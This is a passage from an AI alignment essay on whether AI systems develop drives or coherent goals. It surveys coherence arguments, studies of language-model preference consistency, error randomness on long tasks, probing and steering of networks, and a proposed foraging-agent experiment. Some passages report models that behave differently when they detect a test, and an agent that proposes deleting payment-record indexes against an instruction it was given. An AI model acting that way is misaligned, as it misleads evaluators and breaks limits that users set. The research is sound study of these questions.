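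Dividing outcomes more finely can also make too much behaviour count as coherent. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller is back at the start with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted the visit. Rohin Shah had pointed out that any behaviour can be justified this way. Even a creature that just twitches on the ground maximises a utility function that gives 1 to exactly the twitches it makes and 0 to everything else. Shah argued that coherence therefore cannot imply that a system will pursue goals in any worrying sense.

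### A pressure, but no proof

Grace replied that finding a utility function that fits a creature's behaviour does not show that the creature is coherent inside. She compared two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying a rest, while the other can't agree on whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once its couple agrees.

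In a more realistic example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership because this adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. Some strange utility function would justify these choices. But if the program prefers its user to have more money and a better membership, it is wasting $1 a week and has a reason to change.

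Grace thinks that under this pressure an agent may notice the waste and correct itself, its developers may correct it, or it may lose out to less wasteful competitors. She guesses that the result will usually resemble the original agent with fewer conflicts. An agent that values a red ball at anything between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It will also push harder in one direction because its efforts no longer cancel out.

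She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. People are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, and the argument may not apply at all to a system that has nothing like preferences.

In a neural network, the pressure to be consistent also depends on which losses lower the reward during training. If an agent sells a sandwich and buys it back at a higher price within one training episode, its reward falls, so training discourages the trade. But if a language model praises a plan in one conversation and criticises the same plan in another, it may earn a good rating both times. Training doesn't compare the two conversations, so it doesn't penalise the contradiction. We should therefore expect more consistency within an episode than across episodes, unless developers train for both.

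The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses. The theorems people usually cite prove that an agent that satisfies a list of axioms acts as if it maximises expected utility, but they don't prove that violating an axiom will leave an agent worse off by its own standards.

One of these axioms is completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Competing drives may not meet this requirement. Someone might prefer dinner with dessert to dinner without it, but have no preference between either dinner and a concert. They could then swap the dinner with dessert for the concert, and the concert for the plain dinner, and end up without the dessert. They can avoid this without deciding how the concert compares with either dinner, as long as they remember what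 they have given up and refuse anything worse.

The 2023 essay *Contra "Strong Coherence"* similarly argues that capable agents need not develop a fixed goal that governs everything they do, and that people have not. Grace claimed only that there is a pressure, so neither objection refutes Grace. But together they allow for an agent that avoids obvious waste and still has several drives it cannot rank against each other.

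### Narrow values inside broader ones

Drives could also merge without anyone exploiting their conflicts. Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes value systematisation, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, a child may separately hate seeing a dog kicked and a classmate teased, and later come to think of both as cases of suffering. Her broader dislike of suffering then applies to things her earlier reactions never covered, such as the treatment of farmed fish, and it may turn her against a family tradition she used to enjoy.

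In a language model, separate drives to please users, pass tests and finish tasks might merge in the same way. But more than one broad aim would cover all three. The merged aim might be to get high scores or to be useful to people, and the model's behaviour in training may not show which. So if the drives do merge, the model becomes more consistent, but a developer who knows its original drives still can't predict its final aim.

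Some values don't easily merge into broader ones. Many people accept that all children matter equally and still care most about their own. Other wishes may never last long enough to merge. A reader of Soares's essay compared many human wants to businesses in a healthy economy, where a pie shop opens when pies are profitable and closes without a fight when they aren't. Ngo explains how narrow values could become part of a broader one, but not how often this happens.

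### Do models' choices fit one ranking?

If a language model has one stable set of values, a single ranking should predict its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 models with 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models saw two outcomes at a time and had to answer A or B. The researchers also swapped the order of the options, then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) that together best predicted the choices:

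P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ uses the normal bell curve to turn a number into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, the other outcome has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the result is Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, whereas choosing at random within each pair would produce cycles 25% of the time. Larger models also tended to value a situation more if it was likely to lead to a good outcome. On open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-ranked option over 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

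The basic consistency seems real. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and the fitted rankings predicted 94% of the choices not used to fit them. But requiring a model to answer A or B can make it appear to have a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let 24 models answer that the options were equal or that it depended. When asked directly about their preferences, they gave one of these answers 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

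Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences carried over to slightly different outcomes. For each of 100 outcomes, they made a sequence of seven versions, ordered from least to most desirable. A sequence might range from protecting a few animals to protecting a whole species. When models compared two versions directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. The models then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. A consistent model should choose the outcome at least as often each time it improves, but this held from the first version to the seventh in only about 60% of the sequences.

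A large dip would mean that the model prefers an outcome to its rival and the improved outcome to the original, yet prefers the rival to the improved outcome. A trader could exploit that cycle. However, the test is strict enough to count a fall from 50% to 48% as a dip, and most sequences rose overall. The models respond to improvements, but their choices don't follow an exact ranking.

Consistency did not increase steadily with size either, as the results for one family of models show.

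| Model | Sequences without a dip, reasoning off | Sequences without a dip, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering made all three GPT-5.4 models more consistent, and the smallest model with reasoning was more consistent than the largest without it. But GLM-4.5's consistency fell from 79.5% to 70.7% with reasoning. Consistency also varied by subject. Without reasoning, the models averaged 68% on questions about life and species and 38% on questions about personal freedom, where the people who wrote the training text disagree more.

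A model's choices also depend partly on the task it is doing when asked. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate at which a model traded one for the other was 2.47 times the lowest across tasks.

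Some of these changes affect the kinds of values that worry safety researchers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. When it wrote a video script, it did so for two regions, and in the other conditions it did so for none. A strong drive to prevent self-modification should not disappear when the model writes a news article instead.

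Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether the task changed the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wanted to read. If only the guess changed, the model might have a stable aim of pleasing readers, and its answers would vary without being inconsistent, just as a person might buy food only when hungry. A ranking of outcomes would miss this aim because the aim concerns the reader rather than the outcomes.

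Several consistent rankings can also combine into an inconsistent one. Suppose a third of a model's answers follow the order A, B, C, a third follow B, C, A and a third follow C, A, B. The model will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found preference cycles in seven models that random noise around a single ranking could not explain. For instance, when GPT-OSS 20B had to decide whom a runaway car should hit, it sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

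A mixture of several rankings often predicted these choices better than one ranking did. Competing drives could produce this result if different drives determined the choice on different occasions, but the result is not enough to show that a model has several drives. Describing how some models judged which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life also took several rankings (about four for DeepSeek-R1 14B), and it is hard to see what drive would make a model favour one isotope over another. Chawla and colleagues say that their rankings describe choices and do not identify a mechanism.

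All these studies rely mainly on what models say they would choose. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to standard one-off questions with choices in strategic games. The models gave more weight to their partner's winnings and to the environment in the questions than in the games. A ranking that fits a model's answers may therefore poorly predict what the model does when its result depends on someone else's move.

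The evidence suggests that the models have a stable but coarse ranking, with saving lives above money and money above debt. Almost any system trained on human writing would probably acquire this ranking. The finer rankings change too much between tasks to suggest that the models have settled on one detailed set of values.

### Do errors become more random on longer tasks?

An agent with a wrong but stable aim should make the same kind of mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to divide a model's errors into a consistent part and a random part:

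error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that answers 13 half the time and 15 the other half has an average of 14, so its squared bias is 16 and its variance is 1. Only 1/17 of its mean squared error, about 6%, comes from variance. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is correct on average, so all of its error comes from its variance of 16.

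The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more random their errors were. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Both were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were more random.

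Long reasoning may be a symptom of a model's confusion rather than its cause. When the researchers set a larger reasoning budget, the random share of the errors fell slightly in most models. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced it further. But an agent's actions in the world, such as deleting a file, usually can't be repeated and averaged.

The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less random on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the random share of error stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to copy the steps of a simple optimisation procedure that moves downhill to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers suggest that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to follow it reliably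 over many steps.

The researchers predict that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction goes beyond their experiments, which mostly used tasks with a known correct answer. They therefore measured how models missed a target that someone else had set and did not look for targets of the models' own. They also warn that consistent errors could dominate if the training objective is wrong. Competing drives could produce errors that look random. For example, a small difference in wording might make a model's drive to please outweigh its drive to be accurate on one attempt but not on the next. The researchers' method would count the difference in answers as variance, even though a drive caused each answer.

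### Finishing a task and keeping an aim

Agents that lose track of their target fail Soares's test. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 attempts by agents at tasks in websites, operating systems, databases and a robot simulator. They measured a task's length by the smallest number of useful actions it required, so repeating a failed click 50 times did not make the task longer. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks into one.

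Success often held up for the first few additions and then dropped sharply, with the drop coming much earlier on websites than on databases. Many of the failures involved poor plans for part of the task, lost information or forgotten instructions. In one type of failure, a user tells an agent never to touch a company's payment records, and much later the agent proposes deleting part of the index for those records. The agent can still read the instruction, but it no longer affects what the agent does.

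Newer models can complete much longer tasks than the two Wang and colleagues tested, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. METR rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

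METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest figure is only a lower bound. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length. Rising horizons are consistent with the finding about random errors, because a model can make fewer errors overall while a larger share of them are random.

These horizons measure how well a model pursues a target that someone gives it. Suppose an agent spends 16 hours making a program faster. The next day, given a different prompt, it spends 16 hours reducing the same program's memory use, even though this makes the program slower again. The agent kept to a target for a long time on both days, but it dropped the first target when the prompt changed, so neither success shows that it wants programs to be fast or to use little memory.

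Failing a long task does not show that an agent lacks a drive, either. The agent that overlooked the payment records might have a strong drive to please its user but be bad at keeping track of instructions.

On both days, however, the agent kept working until it had done what the prompt asked. If that tendency is in the weights, it could be a lasting drive to finish tasks. It would make the agent persist until it finished a task, but the person writing the prompt would still choose the task.

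## How could researchers find a drive in a network and test it?

An agent that works until a program is finished may have a drive to finish tasks, or it may follow each prompt out of habit. Psychologists have the same problem with a rat that presses a lever for food, which may want the food or may just be used to pressing. To find out, they change one thing about the rat's situation and see whether the pressing changes. Most of their tests also work on neural networks. Researchers can also copy a network, return it to an earlier stage of its training or change a single number inside it, which they can't do with a rat.

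### Tests from animal research

A drive varies in strength with internal state, so researchers can test for one by changing that state. They deprive animals of food for different lengths of time, give them all the same choice, and then feed them. If food-seeking increases with deprivation and falls after a meal, the behaviour depends on need. But hunger also changes other behaviour. In *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*, virgin female mice normally ignored pups or cared for them, but became more likely to attack them the longer they went without food, up to about three hours. Researchers therefore have to check that deprivation increases food-seeking in particular, and doesn't just make an animal or a network more active.

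Researchers can test whether an agent acts for the sake of an outcome by making that outcome less valuable after training. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats learned one action that earned grain pellets and another that earned sucrose pellets. The next day, each rat was given 15 grams of one food for an hour, which made that food less attractive. Then, for ten minutes, it could perform both actions, but neither produced food. A rat that now does less of the action that earned the food it has just eaten must remember which action leads to which food. If the actions had still produced food, the rat could have learned during the test that one of them had become less rewarding. The researchers later repeated the test with the other food.

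*Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* gives a formula for the result:

index = (V − D) / (V + D)

V is the number of presses for the food that kept its value, and D is the number for the devalued food. A rat that presses 60 times for the first and 20 times for the second scores 0.5, while a rat that presses out of habit should score about 0. If an animal has only one lever, it could press less simply because it is full. *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* controls for this by letting mice eat their fill of ordinary grain on one day and of the pellets they had worked for on another. The mice are full both times, but the pellets lose value only when the mice have just eaten them.

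Researchers can fix a network's weights before the test, but a recurrent network or a language model can still learn from what happens during the test. Researchers should therefore count only the choices the network makes before it encounters the devalued outcome again. Even then, a positive result doesn't prove that the network uses search, because an agent with a successor representation would pass too.

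Blocking the usual route tests what an agent knows about the layout. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* simulates a maze by Tolman and Honzik with three paths to food. The two shorter paths share their last stretch. If a block is on the shortest path before the shared stretch, the animal should take the middle path. If the block is on the shared stretch, the animal should go straight to the longest path, although the middle one has been the best alternative until then. An agent that relies on stored values would try the middle path first, much as the agent in the blocked corridor kept walking into the wall.

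Such results can be misleading. In another of Tolman's experiments, rats seemed to take a shortcut they had never used, but a light hung above the food and they could have walked towards it. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* (Wilson and Wilson, 2018), people in a virtual copy of the maze without such a cue did not choose the most direct corridor. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* combined the results of many attempts and found that the experiment replicates poorly. A test on a network should therefore hide the goal from view. It should also compare the network with simulated agents of known types. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, the routes of rats and people most resembled those of agents with a successor representation, though people also showed some signs of search.

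Researchers can also set two drives against each other. They put food and water in opposite directions, let the agent reach only one, and vary both hunger and thirst. If the agent always has to be hungrier to choose food when it is thirstier, it is trading the two needs off. If it goes for water at every combination of hunger and thirst, it may have a fixed order of priorities or no hunger drive.

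Researchers can test whether a pursuit lasts by interrupting it. They stop agents on their way to food, hold them for a while, feed some of them during the wait, and then release them all. If the agents have a drive, the hungry ones should set off again and the fed ones shouldn't. Agents with a fixed routine should continue whether or not they were fed.

Resuming is weak evidence without that comparison, as a zebrafish experiment shows. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Hadi's report on a talk by Reece Keller, describes a young fish that is held in place and tries to swim, but the virtual scenery around it doesn't move. After a while it gives up, then later tries again and repeats the cycle. Each pause begins when calcium has built up in certain brain cells and other cells then stop the fish's muscles. This cycle doesn't require the fish to remember where it was going.

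### Tests inside the network

*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* summarises three kinds of evidence that AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus produce hunger. The neurons become much more active when an animal goes without food, stimulating them makes the animal look for food and eat, and inhibiting them stops it eating. Researchers could look for equivalent evidence in a network by using a probe to measure a drive's strength, steering the network to increase the drive, and removing the drive.

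The probe is the weakest of the three when used alone, because it shows only that information is present. Suppose a network receives its energy level E and the brightness of the room L. One of its units holds E + L and another holds L. A probe can subtract the second from the first and recover the energy level exactly. But if the network's moves depend only on the second unit, its energy level has no effect on them.

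Something similar may happen in language models. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B move through grids to a goal square. A probe could reconstruct a blurred map of the grid from the model's activity before the model began to reason. The average error in the positions of the goal and the agent was usually two squares or less. Another probe predicted the model's next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. But replacing the activity in a single layer, at the places where the probes had read it, didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in all layers at once, either at the description of the grid or just before the model's answer.

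A model can also match internal activity without matching behaviour. Keller found that a simulated fish with a simple reward for curiosity predicted about 60% of the variation in real fish's brain activity, but the simulated fish never alternated between swimming and giving up the way real fish do.

To remove a drive, researchers can delete the part of the activity that lies along the probe's direction:

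h′ = h − p × (h·p) / |p|²

In the earlier Sokoban example, the activity h = (4, 5) scored 32 on the probe p = (3, 4). The formula subtracts (3, 4) × 32/25, which leaves (0.16, −0.12) and a score of 0. If this stops a hungry agent from seeking food, the researchers should check that it can still reach water and avoid walls, because the change may have damaged the agent more generally. They should also delete a random direction for comparison. If the agent still seeks food, the network may still have a drive, because it may hold a second copy of the same information.

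Researchers can run these tests on copies of the network saved during training. A probe may detect the energy level even in an untrained network, since random weights also pass information along, so it is more useful to compare when energy begins to affect the agent's choices with when steering begins to work. Bush and colleagues used this kind of timing to connect the Sokoban agent's plans with its ability to benefit from extra time.

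Researchers can test how firmly a tendency is established by retraining the agent with altered rewards. They stop rewarding food, or penalize it slightly, and count the updates until the agent stops seeking it. They can then restore the old reward and see whether the tendency returns faster than it first developed. If it does, that would suggest that retraining had suppressed the tendency without removing it.

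### The maze network and its cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, supervised by Alex Turner, used several of these methods on a maze-solving network with 3.5 million weights. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network for their work on goal misgeneralisation, giving it a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese that was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. Mini's group put the cheese elsewhere and studied about 5,200 mazes in which the path to the cheese split from the path to the top-right corner.

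The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. The researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would do so from just three distances. It was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even when they took the walking distance into account. This suggests that the sight of nearby cheese attracts it, which fits shard theory's idea of influences that depend on context.

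About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at them and found 11 in which the activity was highest where the cheese was. They then replaced the activity in these channels with activity from other mazes. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly the location of the cheese, along with some other information.

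Next, they tried to redirect the network by setting a single number, out of 32,768 at that stage, to 5.5. It often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the changed number. To measure this, they used the probability of each step on the direct path to the target:

path score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 when researchers changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. These scores reflect the probability of each step along the path to the target, not the chance of reaching it. If every step on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.695, the agent would walk straight to the target only 2.6% of the time, though it might also get there after a few wrong turns. Moving the real cheese worked better than either change, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. Targets far from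 the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to reach.

Mini and colleagues also recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese. When they subtracted the difference from the network's activity as it ran, the network became much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding the difference did not make it more likely to. They made a similar vector for the top-right corner. Adding this vector attracted the network to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. The researchers could weaken the pull of the cheese and strengthen that of the corner at the same time, so the two tendencies are at least partly separate.

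Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from view, which is more like hiding food from a rat than feeding it. The experiments located the network's target, but not anything that sets how much the network "wants" it, as hunger does in a rat. The same year, Turner and several colleagues steered language models by adding vectors, and the later experiments with pain and sadness directions are part of this line of work.

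### Measuring goal-directedness

A single score for how strongly a system pursues a goal would make different systems easier to compare. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, base such a score on prediction. They ask how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random:

goal-directedness = maximum over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a) − log(1/k))]

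Here a is the agent's action, k is the number of possible actions, and π_β(a) is the probability that an agent pursuing the goal with consistency β would take that action. Such an agent acts at random when β is 0 and almost always takes the best action when β is very large. The sum covers all the decisions of the agent being tested, and E is the average over its behavior.

Suppose a mouse at a fork goes towards cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess scores log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese, or always avoids it, scores 0.69.

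The measure can account for hunger if the goal's definition includes it. For example, a mouse might be hungry half the time, always go for cheese when hungry, and choose at random when full. For the goal "get cheese", it scores 0.13, because it seems to pursue cheese inconsistently. For the goal "get cheese when hungry", it scores 0.35, the highest score possible from the choices it makes when hungry. A researcher who leaves the internal state out of the goal would underestimate the drive.

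But the score cannot distinguish a drive from an instrumental goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect a result only through some earlier event, the agent scores at least as high for that event as for the result. For example, if getting a key automatically opens a chest, a mouse that wants only what is in the chest will score at least as high for keys as for the chest's contents. The score also depends only on behaviour, so it is the same whether the mouse searches or follows stored values. And it can miss a goal that nobody thought to test.

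Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger, and its run is consistent with all four. They add that calculating goal-directedness becomes unmanageable when two mice compete and must each predict what the other will do. They are right that one score can't settle which goal an agent has, but experiments can narrow the possibilities. If the mouse takes bread just as readily, it doesn't want cheese in particular. If it stops running once it is full of bread, hunger is a better explanation than a liking for running to food.

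Ability is another complication, since a system may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, first tested models on the parts of a task, then estimated how well they could do if they used those abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

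In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring them with an unreliable ruler. Suppose two random blocks make a 15 cm tower, and the model measures well enough that it should be able to build an 18 cm tower. If it builds a 17 cm tower, it scores 2/3.

The models, released up to early 2025, measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. None clearly made full use of its abilities on the tasks that required measuring. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did not make full use of its abilities. In another test, a tower of 15 blocks fell down partway through, and the models could give up or rebuild it. This is close to an interruption test. Apart from the Gemini models, those with higher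 scores on the other tests were more likely to rebuild.

Everitt and colleagues measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt. They note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would discourage repeated measurements. A low score could therefore come from weak pursuit of the given goal or from a strong competing drive. To find out which, researchers could let the model take ten measurements with one short command. If it then measured enough, the preference for brevity probably caused the low score.

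### A study of artificial hunger

Simmons-Edler and colleagues gave their foraging agent needs, but rewarded it directly for meeting them. A better study would include agents that get no reward for eating, and test whether they still develop a drive for food.

The agent could live in a 15-by-15 grid with new walls in every episode, two stores of berries, a pool of water and scattered gems. It has an energy level and a water level between 0 and 100, and both fall by one on every step. A meal or a drink adds 30 to the relevant level. The agent is a small recurrent network whose input shows the whole grid except what is inside the stores. Researchers train ten copies on each of four reward schedules, starting each copy from different random weights.

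| Schedule | What earns reward | What eating is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 for every meal or drink | The reward itself, as an empty level does no harm |
| Homeostatic | The amount by which a meal or drink reduces the total drive in Keramati and Gutkin's formula | The reward, which is larger when the agent is hungrier |
| Gems | 1 for every gem, nothing for food or water | Staying alive, as the episode ends if a level reaches zero |
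| Gems without a gauge | The same, but the agent cannot see its levels | The same, but the agent has to remember when it last ate |

The gems schedule gives food a value that depends on hunger, although nobody wrote this into the reward. Suppose the agent collects a gem every ten steps on average, has plenty of water, and can reach only one more meal. The meal gives it 30 extra steps, which begin when its present energy E runs out. With a discount of 0.99 per step, those steps are worth about

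0.1 × 0.99ᴱ × (1 − 0.99³⁰) / 0.01 = 2.6 × 0.99ᴱ

This is 2.1 when the agent's energy is 20 and 1.4 when it is 60. Training should therefore make the agent more likely to pass up a gem for a meal when it is hungry. But the calculation doesn't show whether the agent will acquire a drive for food or eat only so that it can collect gems.

Some training episodes should continue after all the gems have gone. Nothing the agent does then earns or costs any reward, so training neither encourages nor discourages eating. In other episodes, one colour of berry should turn bad and start to reduce energy, so that the agent learns that food can change. After training, the researchers fix the weights and use new grids. For each test they make exact copies of the agent at the same moment and change one thing:

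- For deprivation, they set the energy level to 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 at a fork between food and a gem. For agents without a gauge, they vary the time since the last meal.
- For devaluation, they let the agent find red berries in one store and blue in the other, give it a bad red berry in a separate room, and record which store it heads for when it returns.
- For the blocked route, they put a wall on a stretch shared by the two shortest ways to the food.
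- For conflict, they put food and water behind two doors and close one as soon as the agent enters the other.
- For interruption, they lock the agent up for 20 steps on its way to food and raise the energy of half the copies to 90 before releasing them.
- For the purpose of eating, they compare hungry agents in grids with and without gems.

The last test matters most for agents on the gems schedules. If they still go to food when they are hungry and no gems are left, training has given them a drive for food, which never earned a reward. But an agent might keep eating because it expects more gems to appear, so the researchers should check that it has stopped looking for them.

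They would then train a probe to predict from the network's memory whether the agent will choose food at a fork. Steering along the probe's direction should send a full agent to the food, and removing the direction should send a hungry agent to the gem. The agents on the flat schedule are a useful control, because a probe may read their energy level even though it doesn't affect their reward. Repeating these tests on copies of the network saved during training could also show a change in why the agent eats. It might at first eat only when there are gems to collect, and later eat whenever it is hungry.

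With 500 grids per test, a choice rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Researchers would also need to test several networks, because 500 choices by one network describe only that network. If seven of ten networks trained on the same schedule developed a drive for food and three did not, chance events in training would partly explain the difference.

Each test also gives evidence about how the agent gets its food. Reflexes, stored values and search explain how it chooses, while an instrumental goal explains why, so an agent can fit two columns of the following table. The table's predictions are for an agent on the gems schedule.

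| Test | Chain of reflexes | Stored values | Search over plans | Instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the energy level | No change, unless hunger is a trigger | More visits to food, if the values depend on need | More visits to food, by new routes if necessary | More visits to food, but only if there are gems |
| Turn one berry bad | Still goes to it | Still goes to it until it has found bad berries there | Avoids it on the first choice | Avoids it once it knows that the berry shortens its life |
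| Block the shared stretch | Walks into the wall or gets lost | Tries the old route first, unless it learned a rule for walls | Takes the open route at once | Depends on how it chooses routes |
| Food against water | The more noticeable one wins | The one with the higher stored value wins | The one with the better predicted result wins | The one that allows it to collect more gems wins |
| Interrupt, with or without feeding | Resumes if the trigger is still there | Resumes if food still has the higher value | Resumes if food is still the best option | Resumes if it needs energy to collect gems |
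| Remove all gems | Still eats | Still eats, unless the values depend on seeing gems | Still eats if food is its goal | Stops eating |
| Probe | Finds the triggers | Finds the value of nearby squares | Finds several routes and their results | Finds a link between food and later gems |
| Steer or remove hunger | Little effect, unless hunger is a trigger | Changes the choice between food and gem | Changes which route the agent selects | Changes the choice only if there are gems |
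| Follow through training | Steps nearest the food appear first | A preference for food spreads back from the store | Good detours appear together with readable routes | Eating depends on gems throughout |
| Retrain so that meals cost reward | Separate reflexes fade at different times | Values fall near the food first | All routes to food become less attractive together | Stops early if the agent can collect gems without eating |

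No single row is enough to identify a drive. An agent has a drive if it eats more when hungry, keeps eating without gems and changes its choice under steering, regardless of how it finds the food. If it also avoids the bad berry and takes the right detour on the first attempt, it probably has a world model. Showing that it searches would require evidence that it compared several routes, since it could also get round the wall by predicting only one.

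### Prompts, roles and recognising a test

These tests are harder to run on language models, because researchers usually change a model's situation with text, and the text also suggests what to do. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some of their grids, much like the spare keys in the mouse's game. Their model picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistakes were moves towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a key lay on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time.

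This could be a weak drive for keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. It may also have inferred that picking up the key was part of the puzzle. Researchers could test whether the word matters by calling the same object a spoon. If the model stopped going for it, the word "key" was responsible. The model would be responding to what the object does if it then went for spoons in grids where a spoon had once opened a door.

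Deprivation is especially hard to test by describing it, because telling a model that nobody has praised it for days may prompt it to play someone who feels neglected. Researchers could instead give the model 20 ordinary exchanges in which different users thank it, either all warmly or all curtly, and then have a new user ask for its opinion of a weak poem. If the model has a drive for approval that can be satisfied, it should flatter the new user less after the warm exchanges than after the curt ones. If it flatters more, it may simply be continuing the friendly tone. The earlier praise has to come from other people because the model could also learn what the new user likes from that user's praise.

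Steering changes a model's state without adding words, but as with the pain direction, it may only make the model play a character. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with several characters, including one who doesn't care what people think.

A model may also detect that it is in an experiment and behave as the researchers seem to want. A shutdown warning in the middle of some simple maths, for example, is good evidence of a test. Researchers could hide the choice in ordinary work, and they could also look for activity that represents being tested and remove it. They would need to check that activity in the same way as hunger, because a model can represent that it is being tested without this affecting its behaviour.

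## Is a system of drives safer than one that optimises a single goal?

In the discussion under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett gave a reason to doubt that an agent with several competing drives is less dangerous than one that searches for the best way to reach a single goal. He argued that people are not optimisers as *Risks from Learned Optimization* defines the term. Yet people are dangerous, so a machine could also be dangerous without being an optimiser.

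Wei Dai, the reader who had brought up the September 11 attackers, asked Barnett to name people who had been highly dangerous without deliberate planning. Barnett named nobody and admitted that he hadn't argued the point adequately. His inference has a gap, because even if people rarely search, they could do most of their serious harm when they are searching.

A driver who falls asleep at the wheel does harm without planning it, but the harm usually ends with the crash. A ruler who orders an invasion in a fit of anger can do longer-lasting harm, and may plan none of it because the generals do the planning.

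### The lander that follows red

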